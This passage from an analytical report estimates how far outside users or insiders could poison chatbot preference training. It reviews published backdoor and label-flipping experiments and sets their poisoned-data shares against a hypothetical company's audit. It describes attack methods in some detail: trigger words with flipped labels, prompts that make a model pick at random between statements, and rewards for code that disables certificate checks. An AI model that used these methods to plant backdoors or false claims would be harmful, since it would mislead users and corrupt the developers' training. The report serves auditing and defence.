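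A topic that attracts one rating in 5,000, as water filters do at Harbour, would then have 20 to 2,000 honest ratings in the training set. For a topic that attracts one in 100,000, the range is 1 to 100. Auditors outside the company should use both ends of the range in their estimates, because a single midpoint hides a hundredfold uncertainty. Someone inside the company can get a much better figure by counting the ratings on the topic in the final training file. This count doesn't require multiplying five uncertain fractions, and it accounts for topics that users rate unusually often or rarely.

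### Why frequent updates leave fewer honest ratings

$V$ grows with the length of the collection period, so a company that trains twice as often has half as many honest ratings in each round. The code editor company Cursor collects data over very short periods for its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather data for the next training step.

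That works out at 25 to 33 million requests per cycle, compared with 36 billion in a quarter. The number of usable reactions is smaller, because Tab shows no suggestion when its confidence is low. Jain describes the approach as unusual, writing that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or relied on paid labellers, and released a new model every few months.

Cursor needs fresh data because of the training method it uses. A policy gradient method adjusts the model in the direction

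$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\big]$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for suggestion $y$ in situation $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change in the model's adjustable numbers that raises a quantity fastest. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over suggestions from the current model. After an update, reactions to the previous version no longer give the right average, so Cursor releases the new version and collects again. A false reaction then loses its direct influence within hours, although the change it made to the model carries over.

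Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learns in a similar way from longer exchanges. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, or word fragments. Cursor doesn't say how many exchanges that is. If one exchange averaged 20,000 tokens, two billion tokens would cover 100,000 exchanges. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and progress is visible only with large batches, which limits how small a cycle can usefully be. They also test each new version before release. Simulated coding tasks remain the main way of training such models.

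Shorter training rounds help an attacker who can submit many false ratings at once. If Harbour's company switched from quarterly to daily training and kept its other settings, each round would have about 22,000 usable honest ratings. If an attacker spread 10,000 false ratings evenly over the quarter, the poisoned share would stay at 0.25%. If the attacker submitted them all on one day and the filters treated them no differently, the share in that day's round would be about 18%. On average, only 0.22 honest ratings on water filters would reach each day's training set, so about four rounds in five would contain none.

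One round may not achieve much, though, if each update moves the model only slightly. Later rounds also bring new honest ratings of whatever the attack changed. Jain gives a simplified reward for Tab that shows how these ratings correct the model: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Suppose Tab shows a poor suggestion 1,000 times and honest users accept it 20% of the time. The rewards add up to 200 × 0.75 − 800 × 0.25 = −50, so the model learns to show it less. If an attacker adds 200 false acceptances, the total becomes +100 and the model learns to show it more. Once the attacker stops, the total falls further below zero than before, because the model now shows the suggestion to more honest users.

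The correction depends on enough honest users encountering the fault and recognising it. A programmer knows at once that a suggested edit is unwanted. If a chatbot becomes too flattering, users can see evidence of it in every conversation. Harbour's false claim about a water filter is much harder to correct. With daily training and the claim in 30% of answers on the topic, honest users would rate about 1.3 answers containing it each day. At a sampling rate of 5%, one of those ratings would reach training about every 15 days, and it might well be a thumbs-up from someone who believed the claim.

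A company can also accidentally weaken this correction by dropping the wrong records. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a faulty request to read a file or run a command). Because those examples never brought a negative reward, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping those examples as negative ones. A chatbot company that discarded thumbs-down ratings as too noisy could likewise lose the ratings that would have reversed an attack.

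Reusing old ratings has the opposite effect to frequent updating. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five, though neither says how long it uses a rating for training. If Harbour's company retrained every quarter on the past two years of ratings and still sampled 5% of them, one quarter's attack would contribute about 250 false ratings to each of eight successive rounds. Their share of the ratings in each round would be about an eighth of the original share.

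## What attackers with an annotator's access have achieved

In the last estimate for Harbour, false ratings made up 0.25% of the training set. Only experiments can show whether that would be enough to corrupt the chatbot. The most quoted figures lie between 0.5% and 5%. They come from a few papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on open models with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

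The attackers in these papers had at least as much access as a paid annotator. Some could also read the whole dataset, change other people's labels, or write the answers themselves.

### A trigger word and 212 flipped labels

Rando and Tramèr's attacker comes closest to a chatbot user, because the attacker chooses the prompt and the label while a model writes the answers. They used the harmlessness part of a public Anthropic dataset, about 42,500 comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers, and an annotator's choice of the less harmful one. To simulate the attack, they added a trigger word to the end of each prompt in a random subset and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as preferred.

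They then trained reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions (7B and 13B) of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. Accuracy here is the percentage of about 2,200 test pairs in which the reward model scores the harmless answer higher.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations | 7B accuracy with trigger | 13B accuracy with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
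| 1% | about 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

The first 212 conversations caused most of the damage, and doubling the poisoned share to 1% added almost nothing at the 7B model size. On prompts without the trigger, every poisoned model's accuracy stayed between 74% and 77%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. Six other triggers, one of them a single character, gave similar results.

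Seeing the whole dataset helped the attacker little in this experiment. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, the 7B model's accuracy fell to 49% with 0.5% of the data poisoned. It fell further when they chose pairs at random.

Putting a backdoor in the chatbot took about ten times as many poisoned conversations as the 212 that were enough to corrupt the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots with PPO against the poisoned 7B reward models, then compared their answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared at 5% poisoning for both model sizes and grew stronger at 10%. It also worked on subjects that the poisoned data didn't cover.

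Two variations succeeded at a 3% poisoning rate. One poisoned only prompts about murder, and its backdoor worked on that topic but spread little to others. The other ran PPO for two passes over the prompts instead of one, and its backdoor was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%.

Two training passes over data that is 3% poisoned expose the chatbot to poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, compared with 2,130 times for one pass at 5%. Rando and Tramèr infer that the poisoned share matters more than the number of exposures. But the second pass repeats the same 1,280 prompts, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of adding new false ratings to a larger dataset.

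### Why the chatbot resisted longer than its reward model

Accuracy measures only how often the reward model ranks answers correctly, but PPO responds to the size of the reward. Rando and Tramèr found that the reward models became more confident in their wrong rankings as the poisoned share grew. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, a harmful answer may score so little above a safe one that the penalty for drifting from the original model cancels the gain.

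The trigger also appears less often during PPO when a smaller share of the data is poisoned. If the developer reuses the annotators' prompts, the trigger appears in one prompt in 200 when the poisoned share is 0.5%, and in one in 20 when it is 5%.

Rando and Tramèr suggest a further reason. Human annotators often disagree about which answer is less harmful, so a training method that works with their labels must already tolerate many wrong ones.

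The 5% figure assumes that prompts are reused and that nobody checks the labels for signs of an attack. Rando and Tramèr think 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also warn that weak checking could be a bigger problem where developers automatically take in feedback from chat interfaces open to millions of untrusted users.

The attack in this experiment was also harder because the answers came from Anthropic's models, not from the LLaMA-2 models under attack. Unlike a chatbot user, the attacker couldn't search for prompts on which the target was easy to influence.

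### Choosing which labels to flip

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who can read the entire dataset and flip any label in it. Its method, RankPoison, is designed to make a chatbot's answers longer, which raises costs because many companies charge by the token.

RankPoison starts with pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer. It keeps those whose two answers score most similarly on a clean reward model for safety, so that flipping their labels does little visible harm. It then flips the labels on the pairs that differ most in length.

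Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, or about 16,500, in a public safety dataset of 330,000 pairs. The resulting LLaMA-7B chatbot gave a longer answer than its unpoisoned counterpart to 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. Randomly flipping pairs where the shorter answer had won produced longer answers to 57% of prompts and an average of 74 tokens.

Neither RankPoison nor random flipping worked when 1% of the ratings were flipped, and RankPoison needed at least 3%. Choosing which ratings to flip also made the attack harder to notice, since the share of harmful answers rose from 7% to only 10% with RankPoison but to 14% with random flips.

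The reward model changed much less than Rando and Tramèr's did. It preferred the longer answer in 42% of test pairs before the attack and in 50% after it, yet training the chatbot against it with PPO made answers a third longer. Length probably responds so readily because a chatbot's answers always vary in length, so PPO always has longer ones to reinforce. It has few harmful answers to reinforce when the chatbot usually refuses.

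Wang and colleagues got a similarly large effect by flipping 5% of labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. The share of the chatbot's answers with exclamation marks rose from 1.7% to 76%.

Selection also explains the best-known figure for DPO. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025; the published version of their 2024 paper) used the same comparisons as Rando and Tramèr and tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

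The attacker first trains a model with DPO on the clean data and computes, for each pair, the margin by which the model scores the preferred answer above the other. The attacker then adds a trigger to the pairs with the largest margins and flips their labels.

DPO weights pairs by margin, which may explain why flipped pairs are effective. If honest ratings have already taught the model a margin of 4 on one kind of pair, another honest pair of that kind has a weight of 0.018, while a flipped one has a weight of 0.982, about 55 times as much. This is a simplification, because the model can learn to treat prompts with the trigger separately.

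Pathmanathan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5. For LLaMA-2 after five epochs, the averages were:

- 3.42 with a selected 0.5% of the data poisoned
- 3.43 with a random 4% poisoned
- 2.26 with a random 0.5% poisoned, about the same as with 0.1%

Attacking DPO therefore takes one-eighth as many poisoned pairs as attacking PPO only if the attacker can choose which pairs to poison. With random pairs, the attacker had to poison about 4% to 5% of the data, close to Rando and Tramèr's figure for PPO. Even with selected pairs, poisoning 0.5% worked only after repeated training, since the average was only 2.09 after two epochs.

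Even after seeing the data, an outsider would find it hard to copy this selection without a model close to the one the company will train. The best 0.5% of pairs for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, and LLaMA-2's had almost nothing in common with either.

Without a trigger, the attacker had to poison about 25% of the data to make a model generally more harmful, even when selecting which pairs to poison, and 50% when the pairs were random. A trigger lets the model learn the attacker's preference as an exception, whereas false ratings without one contradict honest ratings on the same kind of prompt.

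Flipping a label removes an honest rating and adds a false one, whereas a chatbot user can only add ratings. Suppose 400 honest ratings favour a true answer over a false one. An attacker could give the false answer a majority by flipping 201 of those ratings, but would need 401 false ratings if they could only add new ones.

### Writing the answers as well

An attacker who wants a chatbot to promote a product needs an answer that mentions it. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) let the attacker write such an answer in *Best-of-Venom*. The attacker aimed to make a chatbot mention a company, group or organisation, such as Pfizer or Planned Parenthood, in a positive or negative light, without any trigger.

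Baumgärtner and colleagues took prompts from two public datasets and used a language model to insert the planted mention into answers that people had preferred. They then added 3,500 pairs to one dataset (1% of its original size) and 2,000 pairs to the other (4.6%). Most of the pairs trained the reward model to favor the planted mention, while others trained it to mark down mentions with the opposite sentiment.

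The attack also poisoned an earlier stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the chatbot learns to imitate example answers. Planted answers made up 5.1% of the examples from one dataset and 2.3% from the other. The chatbot was therefore trained to copy the attacker's text, whereas a rating normally supplies only a judgement.

The next stage used a simple form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best one, and the chatbot was trained on the selected answers. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. An attack counted as successful if the share of top-ranked answers with the planted mention was rising and had reached at least 10%.

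In 10 of the 12 attempts to produce positive mentions, at least 95% of test prompts led to one, which would be hard for users to miss. Negative mentions were less reliable, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers.

The attacks' success depended heavily on how often the chatbot made the planted mention before reinforcement learning. Every attack succeeded where that rate was above 5.3%. At a rate of 5.3%, the chance of at least one planted mention among 32 answers is $1 - 0.947^{32}$, or about 82%, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.1%.

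A company that samples fewer answers per prompt gives the reward model fewer to choose from. With four answers per prompt, as in Meta's system, if 5.3% of answers contained a planted mention, about 20% of prompts would produce at least one. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the chatbot already mentions the target often enough.

They also tested a possible defence, in which a clean reward model chose among the poisoned chatbot's answers. It rarely chose an answer with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. They recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least not using the same data for both stages.

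In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result varies between models. They poisoned 3% of a preference dataset by having a language model rewrite the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and by adding an everyday question to the end of the prompt as a trigger. They then trained 22 open models on the dataset with DPO.

Fu and colleagues measured success as the increase in mentions of the target over an unpoisoned copy of the same model. Averaged over the four targets, the increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. It also varied by target within a single model, with Llama-2-7B's mentions of Trump rising 96 points and its mentions of Tesla only 4.

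Larger models were not consistently safer. The average increase was 67 points for Llama-2-7B and 12 for Llama-2-13B, but 31 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 78 for Qwen-2.5-14B. An auditor who applies the poisoned share from an experiment on one model to another could therefore be badly wrong in either direction.

Fu and colleagues also report a log-linear relationship between an attack's effect and the poisoned share: the points form a straight line when one of the two is on a logarithmic scale. This suggests a gradual response, unlike the sharp early drop in Rando and Tramèr's reward models. But a line fitted to shares of a few percent is weak evidence about the effect of a 0.01% share.

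### A trigger that ordinary users might type

In *GREAT*, the attacker plants the angry-language backdoor by adding angry phrases to violent prompts and flipping the labels. To choose the phrases, the attacker groups 4,700 phrases generated by a language model by similarity and uses the one nearest the centre of each group.

When 1% of the data (about 425 comparisons) was poisoned using 100 phrases, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with DPO gave harmful answers to 72% of violent prompts containing new angry phrases and 24% of normal prompts.

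The 72% overstates the effect of the angry phrases. A model poisoned with an unrelated trigger word gave harmful answers to 48% of the same kind of angry prompts. This is the closest available baseline, because the main results include no model trained without poison. Compared with that baseline, choosing angry phrases added about 24 percentage points.

The attack also worked against PPO with 1% of the data poisoned. A small model, Gemma-2B, gave harmful answers to 57% of prompts with new angry phrases under PPO and 62% under DPO. This is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's finding that PPO resists poisoning below 5%. The difference may be partly because *GREAT* poisons only violent prompts, a narrower target. *GREAT* also counts harmful answers, whereas Rando and Tramèr measured how far a reward model's scores fell. The 5% figure is therefore not a general minimum for PPO.

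Existing defences did little to stop the attack. In a separate test with 10% of the data poisoned, the strongest of six defences reduced the rate of harmful answers to new angry phrases from 76% to 53%.

### What later work has added

A capable insider may need to flip fewer labels than published counts suggest. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of flips that would steer a reward model to a chosen target. Given one poisoned dataset, its method can find another that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses flips against DPO by an attacker who can change labels in a fixed dataset but can't add comparisons, whereas an outside user can only add them.

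Attackers who add data may need a large poisoned set to mislead preference tuning, according to a 2025 proof cited in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The 2026 paper proposes versions of DPO that resist a limited number of label flips.

Recent experiments have also found that a model can learn a false preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset so that models would express a negative view of AI whenever it came up. The models learned the preference in the training pairs, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts. This gap appeared even though DPO has no separate reward model. A test that only compares the probabilities of two prepared answers can therefore overstate an attack's success.

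### Access and results compared

The table shows the access that each result depended on. Where an attack modified existing records, the prompt column gives the attacker's addition.

| Attack | Prompt | Answer | Label | Saw the dataset? | Poisoned share | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Attacker | Model without safety training | Attacker | Not needed | 0.5% | 7B accuracy with the trigger fell from 73% to 43% |
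| Rando and Tramèr, chatbot trained with PPO | Attacker | Model without safety training | Attacker | Not needed | 5%, or 3% with one topic or a second epoch | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| RankPoison, by Wang and colleagues, PPO | Other people | Models | Attacker flipped existing labels | Yes | 5%, with some effect from 3% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, best of 32 answers | Other people | Attacker | Attacker | Yes | 1% or 4.6%, plus fine-tuning examples | Planted mentions in 18 of 24 tests |
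| Pathmanathan and colleagues, selected pairs, DPO | Attacker added a trigger | Models | Attacker flipped existing labels | Yes, and trained a model on it | 0.5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs, DPO | Attacker added a trigger | Models | Attacker flipped existing labels | Not needed | 4–5% | Harmful answers after the trigger |
| Fu and colleagues, DPO | Attacker added a trigger | Attacker | Rewritten answer stayed preferred | Yes | 3% | 0.7 to 82 points more mentions, depending on the model |
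| *GREAT*, DPO | Attacker added angry phrases | Models | Attacker | Not needed | 1% | Harmful answers to 72% of angry prompts, against 48% with an unrelated trigger |
| Outside user of a released chatbot | User | The chatbot | User | No | | |

### Which results apply to an outside user

The closest matches to an attack on a production chatbot are Rando and Tramèr's attack on the chatbot and Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack with random pairs. Both suggest that an attacker who can't see the other data would need to supply roughly 4% to 5% of the ratings to plant a general backdoor. But the annotators in these attacks had harmful answers to reward. An outsider whose requests the chatbot refuses would have none, and may fail at any share.

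*GREAT* reports effects at 1% from an attack that requires similar access, so an auditor worried about harmful answers to a particular group of users should not treat 4% as safe.

For an outsider, Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% figure is only a warning that a few hundred ratings can corrupt a reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues' 0.5% figure doesn't apply to an outsider, who can't rank the company's data or flip other people's ratings, but it is relevant to an employee who can edit the training file.

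For the same reason, a user could not use RankPoison's selection method, but any user could pursue its goal by rewarding longer answers. The random flips are a better guide to what such a user could achieve, although they too reversed existing labels.

The shares in *Best-of-Venom* and *PoisonBench* don't apply to an outsider who can't add written answers to the dataset. The 5.3% threshold is more useful here. If a company trains through a reward model, an auditor can sample the current chatbot to see how often it gives the answer an attacker would want. At Harbour, the false claim about the water filter appears in less than 1% of answers, so an attack through a reward model would start well below the 5.3% threshold.

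None of these experiments kept the number of false ratings fixed while adding honest ones, so they can't show whether 212 false ratings would have the same effect among ten million. The closest comparison is between Baumgärtner and colleagues' datasets, where the attack worked with 3,500 added pairs (1% of the data) in one and 2,000 (4.6%) in the other. But the datasets also differed in content and in how much poison entered the fine-tuning examples.

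The experiments also leave out the case that matters most for Harbour, in which an attacker who can only write prompts and rate the responses tries to teach the model a harmless-looking false claim without a trigger. *LLM Hypnosis*, by Hilel and colleagues, tested an attacker with exactly that access.

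## What an attacker who can only prompt and rate has achieved

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel and colleagues, July 2025, revised 2026) reports that 200 false ratings made a small model prefer an invented fact in most questions of a multiple-choice test. An attacker trying to mislead other users would need the model to state such facts in answers it wrote itself, which it rarely did.

### Making a model waver between two answers

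A rating has little effect if the chatbot never makes the false claim, or if it always repeats it on request. An attacker can avoid both problems by asking the model to choose at random between a false statement and an ordinary one, because each answer then comes up often enough for a rating to shift the model toward the false one.

The size of this effect follows from the KTO loss. Suppose the model answers the attacker's prompt with the false statement with probability $q$ and with the ordinary one otherwise. Training changes the log odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a small change in the log odds, $\log q$ rises $1-q$ times as fast, and $\log(1-q)$ falls $q$ times as fast. The attacker gets to reward the false statement with probability $q$ and to punish the ordinary one with probability $1-q$. At the start of training, with equal weights for good and bad ratings, the average push from one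 rating is therefore proportional to

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$$

This is largest, at 0.5, when $q$ is one half, and falls to 0.02 when $q$ is 0.01 or 0.99. The balance doesn't need to be exact, since GPT-5's rate of 43% would give 98% of the maximum push and Zephyr-7B's 68% would still give 87%. GPT-5's rate shows that an attacker could get answers worth rating from a strong model, but nobody trained GPT-5 on such ratings, so whether they would corrupt it is untested.

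Hillel and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt. One contained only the random choice, and the other added the ordinary question at the end, so that training would link the false statement to that question.

### An invented animal and 200 false ratings

For the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues invented two things, Wag and Drizzle, for Zephyr-7B to learn about. Wag was an animal from the African jungle, and a language model added details, such as an ability to swim.

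The researchers trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 200 with false ratings and 1,800 from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. Training made one pass over the data in batches of 33, or about 61 updates, with three or four false ratings in an average batch. They trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save computing power.

Each test question asked which of two statements about Wag or Drizzle was correct, one false and one ordinary. An attack succeeded on a question if the trained model gave the false statement the higher probability. The model preferred the false statement 5% of the time before training, and afterwards 51% of the time with the simpler prompt and 65% with the version that included the question.

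Hillel and colleagues tested another attacker who could also write the answers, and that attacker reached 97%, a rise of 92 points from the 5% starting point. The attacker who could only prompt and rate achieved half of that rise with one prompt and about two-thirds with the other. Being unable to write the answers therefore weakens the attack, but by less than companies might assume when they treat ratings as safe.

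The attacks barely changed Zephyr's general ability. On TinyMMLU, a short test across many school and university subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after the attack with written answers, and around 60% after the attacks through ratings alone. A company that checked a new model only with tests like this would have no reason to suspect an attack.

### False headlines and insecure code

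A model has little existing knowledge that could contradict claims about an invented animal, so Hillel and colleagues also tried four false news headlines about real subjects: Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the Federal Reserve and US unemployment. One claimed that Apple had cancelled production of the iPhone 17.

With 250 to 1,000 false ratings, the trained models chose the false headline 75% to 87% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without any. The attack therefore added roughly 40 to 50 percentage points. Hillel and colleagues attribute the high 34% baseline to the weakness of a 7B model, which often makes things up. They repeated the training 60 times per headline for each mixture of false and honest ratings, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. But they tested only four headlines, and others might behave differently.

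In the code experiment, the attacker tried to teach the model a security flaw. When a Python program contacts a website, it normally checks the site's certificate, which proves that the site is genuine. The attacker rewarded code that turned this check off when contacting a cryptocurrency exchange, and gave a thumbs-down to code that left it on. An eavesdropper could pose as the exchange to anyone who used the insecure code. In multiple choice, the model preferred the insecure version 53% of the time after training, compared with 0% to 3% before training.

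The two editions of the paper give different figures for the ratings behind this 53%. One describes 5,000 training examples, 40% of them poisoned, and the other describes 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. The attacker therefore supplied either 2,000 false ratings or 200. Hillel and colleagues' claim that a few hundred were enough fits only the second description. Until someone repeats the experiment, an auditor should treat 200 as a cautious estimate, not an established figure.

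### Few invented facts appeared in written answers

In the open-ended tests, where the model wrote its own answers, the invented facts mostly did not appear. They reached 16% of answers only when the attacker supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples, 25 times as many false ratings as in the main multiple-choice experiment.

The gap can arise because a statement can win in multiple choice and still be very unlikely when the model writes its own answer. Suppose a model answers a plain question with a particular ordinary sentence once in 1,000 tries and with the false sentence once in 100,000. If training makes the false sentence 200 times more likely, it becomes twice as likely as the ordinary one and wins the comparison. It still appears in only one answer in 500, because many other answers are possible.

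Familiarity with particular sentences may also have raised the model's test scores. According to the paper's appendix, the training examples and test questions came from the same file of invented facts. A model can learn to prefer a rewarded sentence without learning to express the same fact in other words.

Insecure code, by contrast, appeared in 60% of open-ended answers. One likely reason is that the attack changes so little of the text. A model asked to contact a website already writes nearly all of the necessary code, and the flaw adds only one short setting to an existing line. To state an invented fact, the model has to depart from what it would usually write within the first few words. If this is right, auditors should worry more about small changes to things a chatbot already writes, such as a default setting or the name of a recommended product, than about entirely new claims.

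Harbour's attacker wants the opposite kind of change. They want a false claim about a water filter to appear in at least 30% of answers to plain questions, and about 250 false ratings would reach training. The best open-ended result for an invented fact was about half that rate, with 20 times as many false ratings. On this evidence, the attack would probably fail, though an auditor who looked only at the multiple-choice results would have expected it to succeed.

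Hillel and colleagues write in the revised abstract that preference tuning can make durable changes to a model's knowledge. The multiple-choice results show that ratings can change more than tone, since the model came to rank false statements above ordinary ones. But the model seldom makes these false statements unprompted, so "knowledge" is a strong word for what changed. The experiments also don't show that the changes are durable, because they tested each model after a single round of training.

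### A much weaker effect under DPO

Most of the experiments used KTO. The results under DPO were only 11% and 5%, compared with 65% and 51% for the main attacks under KTO. According to the revised abstract, the effects persist under both methods, so the vulnerability isn't tied to one of them. The low DPO figures only weakly support that conclusion. An auditor whose company trains with DPO shouldn't apply the KTO percentages.

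DPO's use of pairs may explain part of the difference, and *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* offers it as a possible reason for its own weak results under DPO. DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between two answers, which the model can do without making the preferred answer more likely. If the true answer becomes ten times less likely and the false one stays the same, the gap widens just as much as if the false answer had become ten times more likely. This would explain why false claims are missing from written answers, but not a poor result in multiple choice, where making the true answer less likely is enough for the model to pick the false one.

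DPO isn't a reliable defence in itself, though. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports high success rates against two models that handle both images and text, with only 2% of the data poisoned. Its attacker prepared many candidate pairs of answers and used the ones it calculated would shift the model's preferences most. An outside user can't write the answers or rank them this way. The weak results in *LLM Hypnosis* therefore support only the narrower conclusion that an attacker limited to prompts and ratings has not yet been shown to do much against a model trained with DPO.

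### How closely the experiments resemble a live service

Hillel and colleagues simulated the training records. In place of honest ratings they used UltraFeedback, a dataset that should barely change Zephyr's behaviour because the model had already been trained on it. This isolates the effect of the false ratings. In a live service, the honest ratings would be new, would change the model's behaviour in many ways, and might include some on the attacked topic.

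The false ratings were also more repetitive than a large campaign would need to be. The settings in the appendix call for ten invented details and five ordinary answers about Wag, which make only 50 different pairings before any variation in the question's wording. A company that removed near-duplicates might keep far fewer than 200 of the ratings. The prompts are also distinctive, because few honest users give a chatbot two contradictory statements and ask it to pick one at random. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that companies' private filters may already stop such an attack, and contacted the major providers about it. The experiment included no commercial filter, so its results correspond to an $f$ of 1 in the threat model, where false ratings survive filtering as often as honest ones.

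The order of the statements is a smaller concern. In the paper's printed examples, the false statement comes first in both the attacker's prompt and the test question. If the model was given the statements in that order, part of the 51% and 65% could reflect a learned preference for whichever statement comes first. Swapping the order in half of the questions would be an easy way to check.

Some companies also use thumbs less directly than the experiments assume. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a production chatbot whose team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions largely agreed with the team's main reward model about which chatbot versions were better. But the team found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

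- Users often ignored a clarifying question and rewarded the final answer, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up clustered at the end of conversations, where thanks and goodbyes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed so much between tasks that the model could score an answer by recognising the task.
- The model gave too much weight to a user's mood earlier in the conversation.

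After one version failed, the team used the predictions only as extra scores for ranking several answers that the chatbot had already written. A false rating can then help an unwanted answer win the ranking, but it can't add that answer to the candidates. A claim that the chatbot almost never makes is much harder to plant this way than through KTO applied directly to the thumbs. *LLM Hypnosis* is therefore closer to a test of an exposed design than of a typical one, though companies publish too little to say how common each design is.

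The evidence also rests on one small model, two invented things, four headlines and one coding flaw. A larger model might resist better because it knows more, or it might generalise more readily from the attacker's prompts to ordinary questions. No independent team appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. In the newest related attacks, including *DPOison-VL*, the attacker has access to the training data, so their results can't confirm what an ordinary user could do. A useful replication would train a larger model on genuine user ratings, with a realistic filter, and score the answers it writes.

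### Attacking through prompts alone

Users can influence training without rating anything if the company reuses their prompts during reinforcement learning. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who only submits prompts and leaves the scoring to the company's own reward model. The attacker wants the chatbot to become abusive whenever a certain name comes up. This attacker exploits mistakes the reward model already makes, and so doesn't have to corrupt it first, as Rando and Tramèr's attacker did.

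The attack relies on abusive answers that a reward model wrongly scores as harmless. Chen and colleagues looked for prompts that contain the chosen name and produce such answers. Because an attacker can't see the company's models, the researchers used GPT-2 (a small, older language model) and a classifier of offensive language as public substitutes. One method picked prompts from existing text. The other searched automatically for added characters that made a model repeat an abusive sentence in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot answers these prompts, gets high scores for abuse, and learns to associate it with the name.

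The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B-chat with a politician's name as the trigger. A separate classifier scored the answers for toxicity, with higher scores for more abusive text. The poisoned share is a share of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, not of the ratings.

| Poisoned share of prompts | Selected prompts, without the name | Selected prompts, with the name | Optimised prompts, without the name | Optimised prompts, with the name |
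|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

Before any of this training, the model's toxicity score was 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. The smallest attack, with 1% optimised prompts, had the most striking result, more than tripling toxicity when the name was present. Raising the share to 5% cut the effect sharply, and even 50% didn't restore it. A real relationship between dose and effect would be unlikely to follow this pattern. The table gives no range across repeated runs and no result for a LLaMA-2 trained only on clean prompts, so chance or the ordinary effects of training could account for much of the difference. The 1% result alone is therefore a poor basis for estimating an attacker's budget.

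Smaller models provide better comparisons. Chen and colleagues trained three open imitations of GPT-3, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, on two sets of prompts each. In all six cases, the optimised prompts led to more toxic answers about the politician than clean training did, by 0.02 to 0.20 on the same scale. The selected prompts did so in four cases. But in two cases, randomly chosen prompts containing the name did more damage than the optimised ones. Putting the name into training seems to have some effect whether or not the attacker chooses the prompts well.

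The optimised prompts also worked with "USA", "China" and "iPhone" as triggers, raising toxicity by 24% to 89% over answers to the same questions without the trigger. Training for more optimisation steps on each batch of answers made the models more vulnerable. All of these tests used abusive Wikipedia comments as prompts, so they measure how a chatbot responds to hostile text that mentions the trigger, and a person who asks a polite question about the politician might notice nothing.

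Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on InstructGPT's average of about 38 prompts per user and training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts. At that average, supplying 1% of those sets, or 40 to 200 prompts, would take 2 to 6 users. OpenAI capped each user's contribution to InstructGPT at 200 prompts, so a single user could in principle have supplied them all.

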